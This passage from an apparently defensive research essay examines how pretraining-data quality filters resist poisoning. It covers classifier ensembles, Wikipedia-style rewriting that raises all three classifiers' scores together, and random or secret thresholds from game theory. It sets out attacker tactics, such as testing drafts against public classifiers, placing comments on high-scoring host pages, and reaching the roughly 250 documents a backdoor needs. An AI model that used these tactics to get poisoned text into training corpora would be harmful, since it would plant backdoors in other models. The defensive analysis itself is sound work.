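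The three classifiers' scores are on different scales, so Su and colleagues ranked all documents by each classifier's score and cut each ranking into twenty groups of about 5%, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers, so a document that one classifier puts in group 19 gets 19 even if the other two put it in group 2.

Taking the highest of the three scores is equivalent to using the any-may-admit rule at every threshold, since the highest score reaches a threshold exactly when at least one score does. Taking the lowest score would give the all-must-admit rule, and taking the middle score would give the majority rule. A developer who has already computed the scores can therefore switch between the rules with almost no extra work.

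Su and colleagues measured the ensemble's benefit by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using the text that each classifier rated as high quality in 13 snapshots of Common Crawl.

| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (not in the ensemble) | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
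| Mixtral-labelled | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron-labelled | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Ensemble | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The ensemble has the best score in both columns, but not by much. Its lead over DCLM on the nine benchmarks comes entirely from Social IQA, a three-choice test of social common sense. The DCLM model scored 33.9 on it, about what guessing would give, and the ensemble's model scored 45.7. Without that test, DCLM averages 61.5 and the ensemble 61.1. The safest reading is that the ensemble kept text about as good as DCLM's and more than twice as much of it, which matters a lot to a developer who would otherwise have to repeat data.

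The 25% also indicates how much the members agree. If the ensemble selects everything that any member selects, three independent classifiers with these rates would together select about 30%, and three that agreed as much as possible would select 14%. The actual figure is closer to the independent case, even though two of the members differ only in who rated their training pages.

This helps an attacker, because a planted document needs a high score from only one of the three classifiers, and the maximum rule ignores low scores from the other two. This ensemble therefore makes the corpus easier to get into, although a reader might assume that an ensemble of classifiers makes it harder. Su and colleagues were not designing against poisoning, so this is not a criticism of their work on its own terms.

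### What it costs to require agreement

The obvious remedy is to demand that the classifiers agree, and a second comparison by Su and colleagues makes it possible to work out the price. They ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers over one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. At least one classifier selected 11,359,655 documents, and both selected 1,152,821 of these, or 10.1%. FineWeb-Edu alone selected another 4,022,294, and DCLM alone another 6,184,540. Under an all-must-admit rule, each classifier's selection would shrink as follows:

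FineWeb-Edu: 1,152,821 / 5,175,115 = 22.3% kept, 77.7% discarded
DCLM: 1,152,821 / 7,337,361 = 15.7% kept, 84.3% discarded

A developer who uses DCLM and then also filters with FineWeb-Edu would discard about 84% of the corpus. Some of the discarded documents are presumably bad, but most are probably clean. Models trained on either classifier's selection did about equally well, which would be surprising if the documents the classifiers disagree on were mostly junk.

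The two classifiers agree more often than chance would predict. DCLM rated about 11% of tokens in the larger sample as high quality, so if the two were unrelated, it should have admitted roughly 11% of FineWeb-Edu's selections. It admitted 22%, twice the chance level, but still rejected most of what FineWeb-Edu selected.

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers favour different kinds of text. Su and colleagues listed the thousand web domains from which each classifier selected the most documents, and only 368 were on both lists. FineWeb-Edu selected 20,420 documents from an online dictionary, compared with 4,847 for DCLM. DCLM selected 64,831 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, compared with 17,853 for FineWeb-Edu, and its top sources also included LiveJournal blogs and a fan fiction archive. Requiring both classifiers to approve a document favours text that is both educational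 and conversational, and would discard many good dictionary pages and forum answers.

Raising the DCLM threshold can also discard 84% of a corpus, with less computation than adding a second classifier. The second classifier is therefore worth adding only if it removes more poison than a stricter threshold would while discarding the same amount of text. It should do so when an attacker has written text to score highly on DCLM, because that text would survive the stricter threshold. It would help much less against text that scores highly on both classifiers.

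The developer can also loosen both thresholds, as in the equal-retention arithmetic, but this changes which documents survive as well as how many. Su and colleagues tested their twenty groups by continuing to train a partly trained model on text from each. Group 19, which holds documents that at least one classifier ranked in its top 5%, gave clearly better results than any other group, while results for groups 12 to 18 hardly differed. An all-must-admit rule with loose thresholds rejects some group 19 documents because another classifier ranks them poorly. It replaces them with documents that every classifier rates acceptable, so the corpus could get worse even if its size stayed the same.

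An ensemble designed to keep more data gives an attacker more ways to get documents past the filter, while designing it for security leaves the developer with less data, lower-quality data or both.

### When the classifiers fail together

How much security the developer gets in return comes down to one number. If a filter already has one classifier and the developer adds another under the all-must-admit rule, then

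effort factor = 1 / (share of planted documents admitted by the first that the second also admits)

In the HALFLIFE experiment, Graf and colleagues found that 47.1% of the pages that reached the quality classifier passed it. Suppose a second classifier would also admit 47.1% of the pages that reached the first. If its decisions were independent of the first classifier's, the combined pass rate would be 22.2% and the effort factor 2.1. The 6,300 attempts on pages with comment sections would rise to about 13,400. If it admitted exactly the same pages as the first, the pass rate would stay at 47.1% and the effort factor would be 1.0, so the developer would gain nothing from the second classifier.

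Planted comments would probably fall nearer the bottom of that range, since both classifiers would mostly be scoring the same host article. A measurement from the Common Crawl Foundation also suggests this. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 3 million documents with ten fastText classifiers and found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores lay between websites rather than between pages of the same site. A second classifier would therefore block most placements on some sites and few on others, rather than half everywhere. An adaptive attacker who noticed the difference would face an effort factor closer to 1.

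An attacker who writes the whole document can exploit a weakness that the classifiers share, their sensitivity to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with the two transformers that Su and colleagues trained for Nemotron-CC.

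| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten documents newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mixtral-labelled | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| Nemotron-labelled | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

All three averages rose. The last column counts documents that originally scored 2 or lower. (For FineWeb-Edu, the body of the paper gives 6% and the abstract about 7%.) FineWeb-Edu's average rose least, but it still admitted about 1% of the rewritten text at a threshold of 4, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider it the worst at keeping wrongly promoted documents out of the top scores. They also sorted documents into 26 subjects, and rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average in every one.

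Some of the increase may be deserved, since a clearer page can be more educational, though human raters were less generous than the large model whose ratings such classifiers imitate. These documents weren't poisoned, but the result matters for an ensemble because one change of style moved three classifiers' scores in the same direction.

The design of these classifiers explains why. All three sit on the same frozen embedding model, and only the layer on top differs. If e is the list of numbers that the embedding model produces for a text, and w is a classifier's own list of weights, then

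score = w · e + b

If rewriting a document changes its list by Δ, the score from a classifier with weights w changes by w · Δ. The change Δ is the same for all three classifiers. Their weights are likely to be similar, because the classifiers were trained on the same 460,000 pages and the three large models that rated those pages all rated educational value. A rewrite that raises one score will therefore usually raise the others. Replacing the model that rates the pages produces another classifier but adds little independent checking.

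Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report how many documents crossed all three thresholds at once, which determines how bad this is for an all-must-admit rule. If the promoted documents overlapped as much as possible, 5% crossed all three. If the three were independent, about 0.02% did, some 240 times fewer. Because the classifiers share an embedding, the higher figure seems much closer to the truth. Under the any-may-admit rule, which requires crossing only one threshold, the figure is at least 7% and could be as high as 18%.

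Changing the architecture isn't a guaranteed cure either, since DCLM's fastText classifier and FineWeb-Edu's transformer both favoured Poison Fountain's text over real web text.

### Where classifiers really do disagree

Better evidence of useful disagreement comes from a test unrelated to poisoning. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of open French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested whether quality classifiers help exam questions leak into training data. They took 35 questions with their answers from three benchmarks. Fifteen came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 10 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They hid these among 99,965 FineWeb documents and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers.

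DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked these questions high, though less consistently, and Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not favour them much. The fourth was an older fastText classifier that the Allen Institute had used for its first OLMo model. In general, the classifiers known for producing better models from less data ranked the questions higher.

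If a filter keeps only the top 5% of documents, and all the leaked exam questions are in that 5%, the questions become twenty times as common in the filtered corpus as they were in the crawl. Any planted text that a classifier ranks as highly would also become twenty times as common.

Godey and colleagues attribute the difference to what each classifier was trained to select. DCLM's examples of good text are formatted more or less like worked exam questions, and FineWeb-Edu's ratings came from a prompt about usefulness for teaching in schools. To train their own classifier, Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 English and French documents as low, medium or high quality. The criteria were accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general reader, none of which favours question-and-answer text.

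The pattern doesn't follow the type of model. DCLM is a fastText classifier and FineWeb-Edu's is a transformer, and both favour the exam questions. Godey and colleagues' classifier is, like FineWeb-Edu's, a transformer that learned from a Llama model's ratings, but it doesn't favour them. The two transformers use different underlying networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the question that the rater answered seems to matter more than the type of model. That fits the rewriting study, where three raters answered much the same question and the classifiers failed together.

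Thirty-five documents are a small sample, and exam questions are genuine text that happens to be unwanted. Still, the classifiers do disagree about a recognisable kind of document, and a rule that admits a document only when every classifier admits it could use that disagreement.

The drawback of combining differently trained classifiers would be weaker benchmark results. Godey and colleagues found that their models wrote better text than comparable ones, as judged by another language model, but scored lower on benchmarks. They name possible causes other than their data filter, such as their training code and the order in which they introduced different data, but don't think these played a major role. A classifier may disagree with DCLM because it selects for qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

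Some disagreement between classifiers is less useful than it looks. Ostendorff also computed how similarly twelve classifiers rank the same 462,494 documents, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). The score for DCLM and a fastText quality classifier from NVIDIA's Nemotron family was −0.459. That pair seems ideal for an all-must-admit rule, because a document that one classifier ranks high should tend to be ranked low by the other.

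But the sample mixes languages, and the DCLM classifier scored non-English sites higher while the Nemotron classifier scored English sites higher. DCLM's median score was about 0.29 for websites mainly in other languages and 0.0005 for English ones. Both classifiers learned from English text, so their scores for Portuguese or Japanese pages mean little. An English pipeline would remove those pages before the quality classifier runs, and much of the apparent disagreement would disappear, though Ostendorff doesn't give a separate figure for English documents.

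An ensemble that admits a document only if every classifier admits it will lose good documents that the classifiers disagree about, but it will also reject planted documents that only some of them would admit. The best pair of classifiers would therefore agree on good documents and disagree on planted ones. A developer has to measure agreement separately for each kind, on text that has already passed the earlier stages, rather than rely on one correlation over the whole crawl.

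### Training classifiers to differ

Developers needn't wait for useful disagreement to turn up by luck. They can vary the labels, the features, the architecture or the training objective.

The evidence so far best supports changing the labels, provided that the new labels are based on a different question. Support for changing the architecture is weaker, but doing so can take little extra compute under an all-must-admit rule. Godey and colleagues needed about 2,800 GPU hours to score 6.5 billion English documents with their transformer. If a fastText classifier runs first and keeps a tenth of the documents, the transformer needs only about 280 GPU hours to score the rest of the way through that tenth. An any-may-admit rule doesn't allow this saving, because the transformer would have to score every document that fastText rejected.

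Changing the features means giving one classifier information that the others don't have, such as a site's position in the web's network of links. Ostendorff tested harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web, and found it almost uncorrelated with the twelve classifiers' scores (correlations between −0.09 and +0.21). That independence is desirable, but centrality is a poor guide to quality. When only a tenth of the pages could be collected, choosing sites by centrality yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as choosing at random, depending on the classifier. Choosing with perfect knowledge of each site would have yielded 4 to 8 times as many. A filter that required high centrality would therefore discard good pages nearly at random, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from posting a comment on a popular news site.

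This is an instance of a general limit. Suppose that the scores of two classifiers each have a correlation of r with a document's true usefulness. Then the correlation between the two classifiers is at least

2r² − 1

If two classifiers' scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true labels (an invented figure), their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. At 0.7 the minimum is about zero, so only fairly inaccurate classifiers can be unrelated to each other. Accurate ones have to agree on most documents because they are both mostly right. But planted documents are such a tiny share of the web that two accurate classifiers could disagree about them while agreeing almost everywhere else. Random variation between classifiers won't produce that disagreement, so a developer would have to aim for it.

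Research on image recognition has tried to build such differences into training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, worked with gradients. A classifier's gradient is a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each part of the input on its output. If two classifiers have gradients g₁ and g₂ that point the same way, a change that fools one will tend to fool the other. Training can discourage this by adding a penalty for the size of

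(g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

which is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Yang and colleagues showed that right angles aren't enough, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input. A slightly larger change can reach a region where the gradients line up again. Their method therefore also makes each classifier smooth, so that its gradient changes slowly from one input to the next.

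For the classifiers in the rewriting study, the gradient with respect to the embedding is the weight list w. The penalty would push two such lists towards a right angle, which would probably make at least one classifier less accurate, because both are supposed to predict the same educational ratings from the same embeddings. Text adds another difficulty, because a writer can't change a word by a small amount, and a gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing one word with another.

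An earlier method suits filters even less. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, left the classifiers free to agree on the right answer but rewarded them for spreading their remaining probability differently over the wrong ones. With ten kinds of image, there are nine wrong answers. A filter that sorts documents into "good" and "ordinary web" has only one, so its classifiers can't differ in how they spread the remaining probability.

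### Do weak defenses add up?

The main objection to combining classifiers comes from He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They tested three combinations of defenses for image classifiers. Two were made of parts meant to complement each other, and the third joined three detectors that different researchers had developed separately. With full knowledge of how each combination worked, He and colleagues could fool all three with small changes to the images. They concluded that combining weak defenses is not enough to make a strong one.

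In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defenses they re-examined, including the ensemble that Pang and colleagues had trained for diversity. The original evaluations had generally used attacks that were too weak or badly matched to the defense. An ensemble's members can seem to fail on different inputs until someone searches for inputs on which they all fail.

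One reply is that later methods were designed with this in mind. Yang and colleagues added smoothness because gradient diversity alone had proved insufficient, and they reported more robust ensembles on several image datasets. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method would work on web documents.

A stronger reply is that success means something different for image classifiers than for pretraining filters. He et al. tested whether an attacker could find an altered image that got through. A pretraining filter already admits some poison, and its developer would welcome even a twofold or fivefold increase in the attacker's costs. A combination that fails He et al.'s test could therefore still be useful for filtering pretraining data.

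However, that reply holds only while the attacker keeps failing at random. An attacker who can download every classifier in the ensemble can test a draft against all of them before placing it. Once a style of writing passes them all, it will pass every later time, so the attacker spends the extra effort on preparing the text once rather than on placing it more often. The effort factor, which counts placements, would fall back towards 1. This is a realistic worry, since the DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC classifiers are all public.

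A developer could respond by keeping one classifier in the ensemble private. The attacker could then only hope that text which passes the public classifiers also passes the private one. The fraction that does is the conditional pass rate in the formula for the effort factor. The rewriting study suggests that a private classifier with the same embedding model and a similar rating prompt would add little. One that learned from a different question, as Godey and colleagues' classifier did, is more likely to help. None of these studies measured how much planted text gets past an ensemble that admits only what every member accepts, so the effort factor of 2.1 is calculated and still untested. It is probably too high for an ensemble whose members share their training pages or their embedding model.

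## Making the threshold random or secret

An attacker who tests drafts on a public classifier also needs to know the threshold, which a developer can draw at random or keep secret. OpenAI drew the threshold at random for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, though not for security reasons.

### The random threshold in GPT-3's filter

OpenAI trained a classifier to tell text that it considered good (selected web pages, Wikipedia and books) from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave every Common Crawl document a score s between 0 and 1. For each document, the filter then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 − s. With the setting that OpenAI chose (α = 9) and the software it used, a draw exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^−9. Substituting 1 − s for x gives

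chance of entry = (2 − s)^−9

This is equivalent to using a random threshold. The filter draws a new random number for each document, and the threshold is 1 minus that number. Half of the thresholds are above 0.92.

| Score | Chance of entry | Placements needed to get 250 in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 128,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 9,600 |
| 0.9 | 42% | 590 |
| 1 | 100% | 250 |

The last column assumes that every placement reaches the classifier, so a real attacker would need more.

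OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring documents, but also some unlike the classifier's good examples. It chose α to match the scores of WebText, a collection it used as a stand-in for high-quality text, and found that the model was then better at predicting varied text from other sources.

GPT-3's rule is a weak defense because it lets through about one in 38 drafts that score 0.5, while a fixed threshold of 0.92 would stop them all. An attacker also benefits from polishing a draft, since raising its score from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of placements needed to get it through by a factor of 16.

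Most of the open pipelines described earlier use fixed cut-offs. The newer ones that set a repeat rate for each quality tier come closest to GPT-3's rule. If a tier had a repeat rate of 0.5, the developer would have to keep half of its documents, and choosing them at random would amount to a random threshold.

### When a random threshold removes the profit

Whether randomness deters an attacker depends on how steeply the chance of entry rises with the score. Suppose that an attacker's draft starts at a score of s₀, where it has no chance of entry. Each added unit of score costs k, and an admitted document is worth 1. If P(s) is the chance of entry at score s, then raising the draft to s earns on average

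P(s) − k(s − s₀)

To make rewriting pointless, P(s) must not exceed k(s − s₀) at any score. Under the most permissive rule that meets this condition, P(s) rises in a straight line from 0 at s₀ to 1 at s₀ + 1/k. Drawing the threshold uniformly at random between those two scores produces this rule.

A fixed threshold at s₀ + 1/k also leaves no profit, because reaching it costs k × 1/k = 1, the full value of an admitted document. However, it rejects every good document that scores below it, while the random threshold keeps some of them.

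If s₀ = 0.2 and k = 2, for example, the random threshold falls between 0.2 and 0.7. A good document that scores 0.45 then passes the filter half the time, whereas it would never pass with a fixed threshold of 0.7.

If good documents were spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1, the fixed threshold of 0.7 would keep 30% of them and the random one 55%. A developer could also keep 55% with a fixed threshold of 0.45, but an attacker could reach that score at a cost of 0.5 and make a profit of 0.5 on every document. The random threshold removes this profit but lowers quality somewhat, because about one in nine of the documents it admits scores below 0.45 and replaces one that scores above it.

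GPT-3's rule would also deter this attacker, because a perfect score would cost 1.6. But it would keep only 9% of the documents that score 0.7, while the uniform threshold keeps all of them, so the shape of the distribution matters as much as the decision to randomize.

The calculation covers only attackers who rewrite their documents, and some don't need to. A planted document that already scores 0.6 would pass the uniform threshold 80% of the time. This is realistic, since much of Poison Fountain's text passes the DCLM classifier's threshold without rewriting.

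### What cheap rewriting does to the defense

The ratio k is the cost of raising a document's score divided by the value to the attacker of getting the document in. It falls when rewriting becomes cheaper or when the attacker has more to gain. The table varies k while keeping s₀ at 0.2 and the good documents evenly spread. The last column gives the lowest fixed threshold that leaves the attacker no profit.

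| k | Random threshold drawn between | Chance of entry at a score of 1 | Good documents kept, random | Good documents kept, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 100% | 55% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 and 1.0 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 2.2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 10.2 | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Randomness helps most in the middle of the table. When rewriting is expensive, a fixed threshold already works well. When k falls below 1.25, the range of thresholds extends past the highest possible score, so the filter must reject even some perfect documents to keep rewriting unprofitable. As k approaches zero, so does the share of good text the developer can keep. In practice, the developer would stop trying to make rewriting unprofitable long before then.

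Language models have lowered k. Generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity, and an attacker needs to find a successful rewriting prompt only once. But a cheap rewrite can raise a document's score only so far. The Wikipedia-style rewrites described earlier lifted few low-scoring documents over the threshold.

So the first gains probably take almost no effort and later ones much more. The rule above can allow for this. If C(s) is the total cost of raising a draft's score from s₀ to s, the chance of entry can be as high as C(s) without making the rewrite worthwhile. The developer would then keep the chance near zero for scores that one pass of a language model can reach, and raise it steeply for higher scores. Nobody seems to have measured C(s) for a quality classifier, and it would change with every new language model.

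The host page mostly determines the score of a planted comment, so k depends on how long it takes to find a better page rather than on the effort of rewriting the comment.

### Randomized classifiers in game theory

The argument also applies in strategic classification, the study of people who alter their data to get a better decision from a classifier. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) considered classifiers that accept people with a probability that depends on one feature, such as a test score. They defined efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on raising that feature. For a broad class of cost functions, they proved that the probability of acceptance under the most efficient classifier rises so gradually that nobody gains by altering the feature.

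In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, people who start with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the institution publishes a fixed threshold of 52, an unqualified person at 49 would need three more points, which would cost as much as acceptance is worth, so they don't try. Qualified people at 50 and 51 raise their scores to 52, and the institution classifies everyone correctly.

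Unlike these applicants, the author of a good bicycle article doesn't know or care that it scores 50 and won't revise it to reach 52. A raised fixed threshold works perfectly in the applicant example, but with web text it would exclude all the good documents just below it from the pretraining corpus. The case for a random threshold is therefore stronger for web text than for applicants.

Braverman and Garg also found a serious problem with random thresholds. Once people stop altering their scores, the institution can see their true features and would do better with a sharp cut-off, so the arrangement is stable only if the institution can commit to it in advance. A developer would face the same temptation. After several years without a visible attack, the random threshold would seem to discard good text for no reason, and an engineer who replaced it with a fixed one would probably see benchmark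 scores improve.

The problem gets worse when there are many institutions, because each has little effect on how people behave and little reason to keep randomizing for the common good. Many developers collect training data from the same web. If only one of them randomizes, an attacker still has reason to write text that gets past the others' filters, so that developer accepts the drawbacks of randomizing but does little to deter attacks.

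Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the feature instead, for instance by limiting what the institution learns. In some of their examples, a fixed threshold on noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed threshold on exact ones. It's also easier for an institution to follow a rule about what to measure than to ignore a measurement it already has. A filter could get a noisy score by reading only a random part of each page. Randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that small edits can't change a decision, also randomizes the input.

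#### What the defender should randomize

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allowed the defender to use any classifier whatever. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and found that the defender generally has to randomize. It also loses nothing by restricting itself to simple thresholds on the attacker's reward, so that it flags an item if the corresponding attack would be worth more than a certain amount. If the possible rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on in rising order, and detection costs the attacker c, then in most cases

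probability of using the threshold rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c

Suppose an attacker loses 4 if detected, and rewards rise in steps of 1. Each step then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of detection. The attacker therefore loses an extra 1 on average, which cancels the extra reward. This is the straight-line rule again, with the loss from detection in place of the loss from rewriting. The attacker does best by choosing among the most rewarding attacks and, for the most part, using each as often as normal users produce the same pattern. Planted documents that followed this strategy would be hard to tell from ordinary ones by their frequency.

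A quality classifier doesn't measure the attacker's reward, however, since a dull page can be worth more to an attacker than an excellent one. The equilibrium result therefore supports randomizing a threshold on a document's suspected harm more directly than one on its quality. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that the attacker receives the reward even when detected, as the seller of a malicious app does before the app store removes it. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't suit spam filtering, where a blocked message earns nothing, and it doesn't suit pretraining filters for the same reason.

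Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, removed this restriction and let the defender be unsure what the attacker wants. For one type of attacker, let u be the gain from an undetected attack and d the loss from a detected one. The defender decides on an average gain G that it is willing to allow, and flags the attack with probability

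(u − G) / (u + d)

or never, if u is smaller than G. With several types of attacker, the defender picks a G for each type and uses the highest of the resulting probabilities. In practice it computes this probability for each item and flags the item if the result is at least as high as a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

An anonymous attacker loses almost nothing when a web page is rejected, so d is about zero and the formula becomes 1 − G/u. If G were 1, for example, the filter would reject three quarters of the documents worth 4 to the attacker and half of those worth 2. In both cases the attacker would gain 1 on average.

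Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated the trade-off with 284,807 real card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They assumed that a thief gains the amount of an undetected payment and that blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its amount. When that fraction was 0.6%, the bank's best strategy flagged a 700-euro payment with a probability of about 90%, which implies an average gain to the thief of about 70 euros per attempt. When the fraction was 7.4%, the probability fell to about 10%, which implies an average gain of about 630 euros.

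The example shows why a developer wouldn't normally choose a strategy that removes all of the attacker's profit. Honest items vastly outnumber attacks, so such a strict strategy would raise many false alarms, each of which does some harm. Planted documents are probably a much smaller share of a crawl than fraudulent payments are of card transactions, so the best strategy for a pretraining filter would be even more lenient, unless each planted document did a lot of damage.

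#### A test on spam

The most relevant experiment is in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016), which randomizes more than the threshold. In its game, the defender draws all of a classifier's weights from one probability distribution, and the attacker draws alterations to the data from another. The idea is that an attacker who doesn't know the exact classifier has to make more changes to be equally sure of evading it.

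They tested the method on emails from a public collection of 75,419 messages, two thirds of them spam. They represented each email by which of 1,000 selected words it contained. Using 1,000 emails, they trained four linear classifiers: an ordinary one, their own, and two that other researchers had designed to resist attack. They set each classifier to misclassify 1% of legitimate messages, then let a simulated spammer change more and more words.

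Without an attack, all four detected spam about equally well. As the spammer changed more words, the new method held up better than the ordinary classifier, but so did InvarSVM, an older method that involves no randomness. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the success of both to more even weights. When no single word has much influence, the spammer has to change more words to get the same effect. They leave open how this relates to the use of probability distributions.

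The simulated spammer also had perfect knowledge of the classifier, so the improvement almost certainly didn't come from hiding information. The experiment is better evidence for even weights than for unpredictability. A developer could apply this to a fastText classifier without randomness by limiting how much any one word can contribute to the score, though that might make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pages.

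### One draw for everything or one for each document

All of these models assign a value to each attack separately, but whether a backdoor works depends on the number of poisoned documents. A few may do nothing, while 250 may be enough. It therefore matters whether the filter draws a separate threshold for each document or one for the whole corpus.

Suppose an attacker places 2,000 documents with the same score, and a random threshold admits a document with that score 20% of the time. With a separate draw for each document, about 400 get in. The number is between 365 and 435 in about 95% of cases, so the attacker is practically certain to exceed the 250 needed. With one draw for the entire training run, there is a 20% chance that all 2,000 get in and an 80% chance that none do. The average is 400 in both cases, but using a single draw reduces the attacker's chance of success from nearly 100%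 to 20%.

A developer could also draw a separate threshold for each website. The next table shows the chance that at least 250 documents pass the filter, for this attacker and for one who places half as many documents. The numbers are illustrative, and each attacker divides the documents equally among the sites.

| Filter draws a threshold for | 2,000 placements | 1,000 placements |
|---|---|---|
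| Each document | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Each site, attacker uses 40 sites | 92% | 27% |
| Each site, attacker uses 8 sites | 83% | 50% |
| The whole training run | 20% | 20% |

If the undefended filter admitted all these documents, the effort factor would be 5 in every row, because each document's chance of entry falls from 100% to 20%. The effort factor is based on averages, so it can't distinguish these designs. A developer comparing them also needs the probability that the attacker gets the required number of documents through the filter.

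With separate draws, that probability depends on the number of placements. An attacker needs about 1,370 placements to be 95% sure of getting 250 in, and each further placement raises the probability. With a single draw, 20,000 placements at the same score would still succeed only 20% of the time, and the attacker can improve the odds only by writing documents that score higher. But a single draw also gives a 20% chance to a small attacker, who would almost certainly fail against separate draws.

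Drawing a threshold for each site lies in between. It could limit someone who fills a few websites with generated pages, but it would do little against attacks through comments, since an attacker who posts each comment on a different site gets nearly as many draws as comments.

A single draw also makes the corpus less predictable. With the threshold range of 0.2 to 0.7 from the earlier example, the developer would keep 55% of good documents on average, but any one run could keep as few as 30% or as many as 80%. A developer who disliked the result would be tempted to draw again, and redrawing until the threshold suits the training budget would make it much less random.

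A random threshold gives less protection over several training runs. Planted pages can stay on the web for years, and each run that draws a new threshold gives them another chance to pass the filter. If that chance is 20% per run, the chance that they pass in at least one of five runs is 67%. The same is true if five developers each draw one threshold.

### What a secret threshold can hide

A secret threshold is a single draw that the developer doesn't announce. Suppose the attacker knows only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and considers every value equally likely. With k = 2, the expected net gain from rewriting is zero, just as with the random threshold. But the developer can choose 0.45 and keep every good document that scores above it, so secrecy seems to deter the attacker equally well without randomly losing good documents.

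An attacker who wants to be certain of success also has to aim for 0.7, which takes an effort of 1, even though reaching 0.45 would be enough and would take only 0.5. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) develops this idea formally. In its model, the people being classified know only a set of possible classifiers, such as a range for each parameter. The institution chooses that set together with the real classifier to make its decisions as accurate as possible. A developer could do something similar by publishing a range for the threshold.

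Secrecy has a further advantage in pretraining because feedback is slow and vague. A spammer can send a message to a test account and find out within seconds whether it arrived, but someone who plants text for a closed corpus has to wait until the developer releases a model, perhaps a year later, and can then only test whether the model behaves as the attacker intended. A failure could mean that the crawler missed the pages, an earlier rule removed them, they fell below the threshold or later training erased the effect.

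A secret rule is harder to protect when people can easily see its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit agency. Applicants learn the agency's decisions about them, so many applicants together can work out roughly how it decides. Open pretraining corpora can reveal a filter's secret threshold in a similar way. If a developer releases the filtered documents and the classifier is public, anyone can score the documents and see where the scores stop.

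#### Does secrecy hurt the developer?

According to the main theoretical work on undisclosed classifiers, secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as a classifier's error when people have to guess how it works, minus its error when they know. The price can be positive, in which case the institution would do better to publish the classifier. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them as the first to show this.

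Suppose everyone believes the threshold in Braverman and Garg's example is 51, when it is actually 52. A qualified person at 50 alters their data to gain one point and is rejected, and a qualified person at 51 does nothing and is also rejected. The real and believed thresholds disagree only about people at 51, but the institution wrongly rejects people at both 50 and 51. Ghalme and colleagues call this wider group the enlargement set. It can be large even when the guess is good, because people who alter their data tend to stop right at the boundary they believe in. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could substantially increase the institution's errors and that it disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had less information to learn from.

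This objection is weaker for web text. Secrecy does harm when an institution has raised its threshold because it expects qualified people to make an effort to reach it, and they fall short because they don't know where it is. Most people who write good web pages aren't trying to pass a filter, so they can't misjudge the effort needed. Some of the people who do try to reach a pretraining filter's threshold are attackers, and the developer wants them to fall short. The objection could become stronger if honest publishers started to write for training corpora as they now write for search engines, because secrecy would then favour those with the best information about the filter.

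#### Why secrecy may not last

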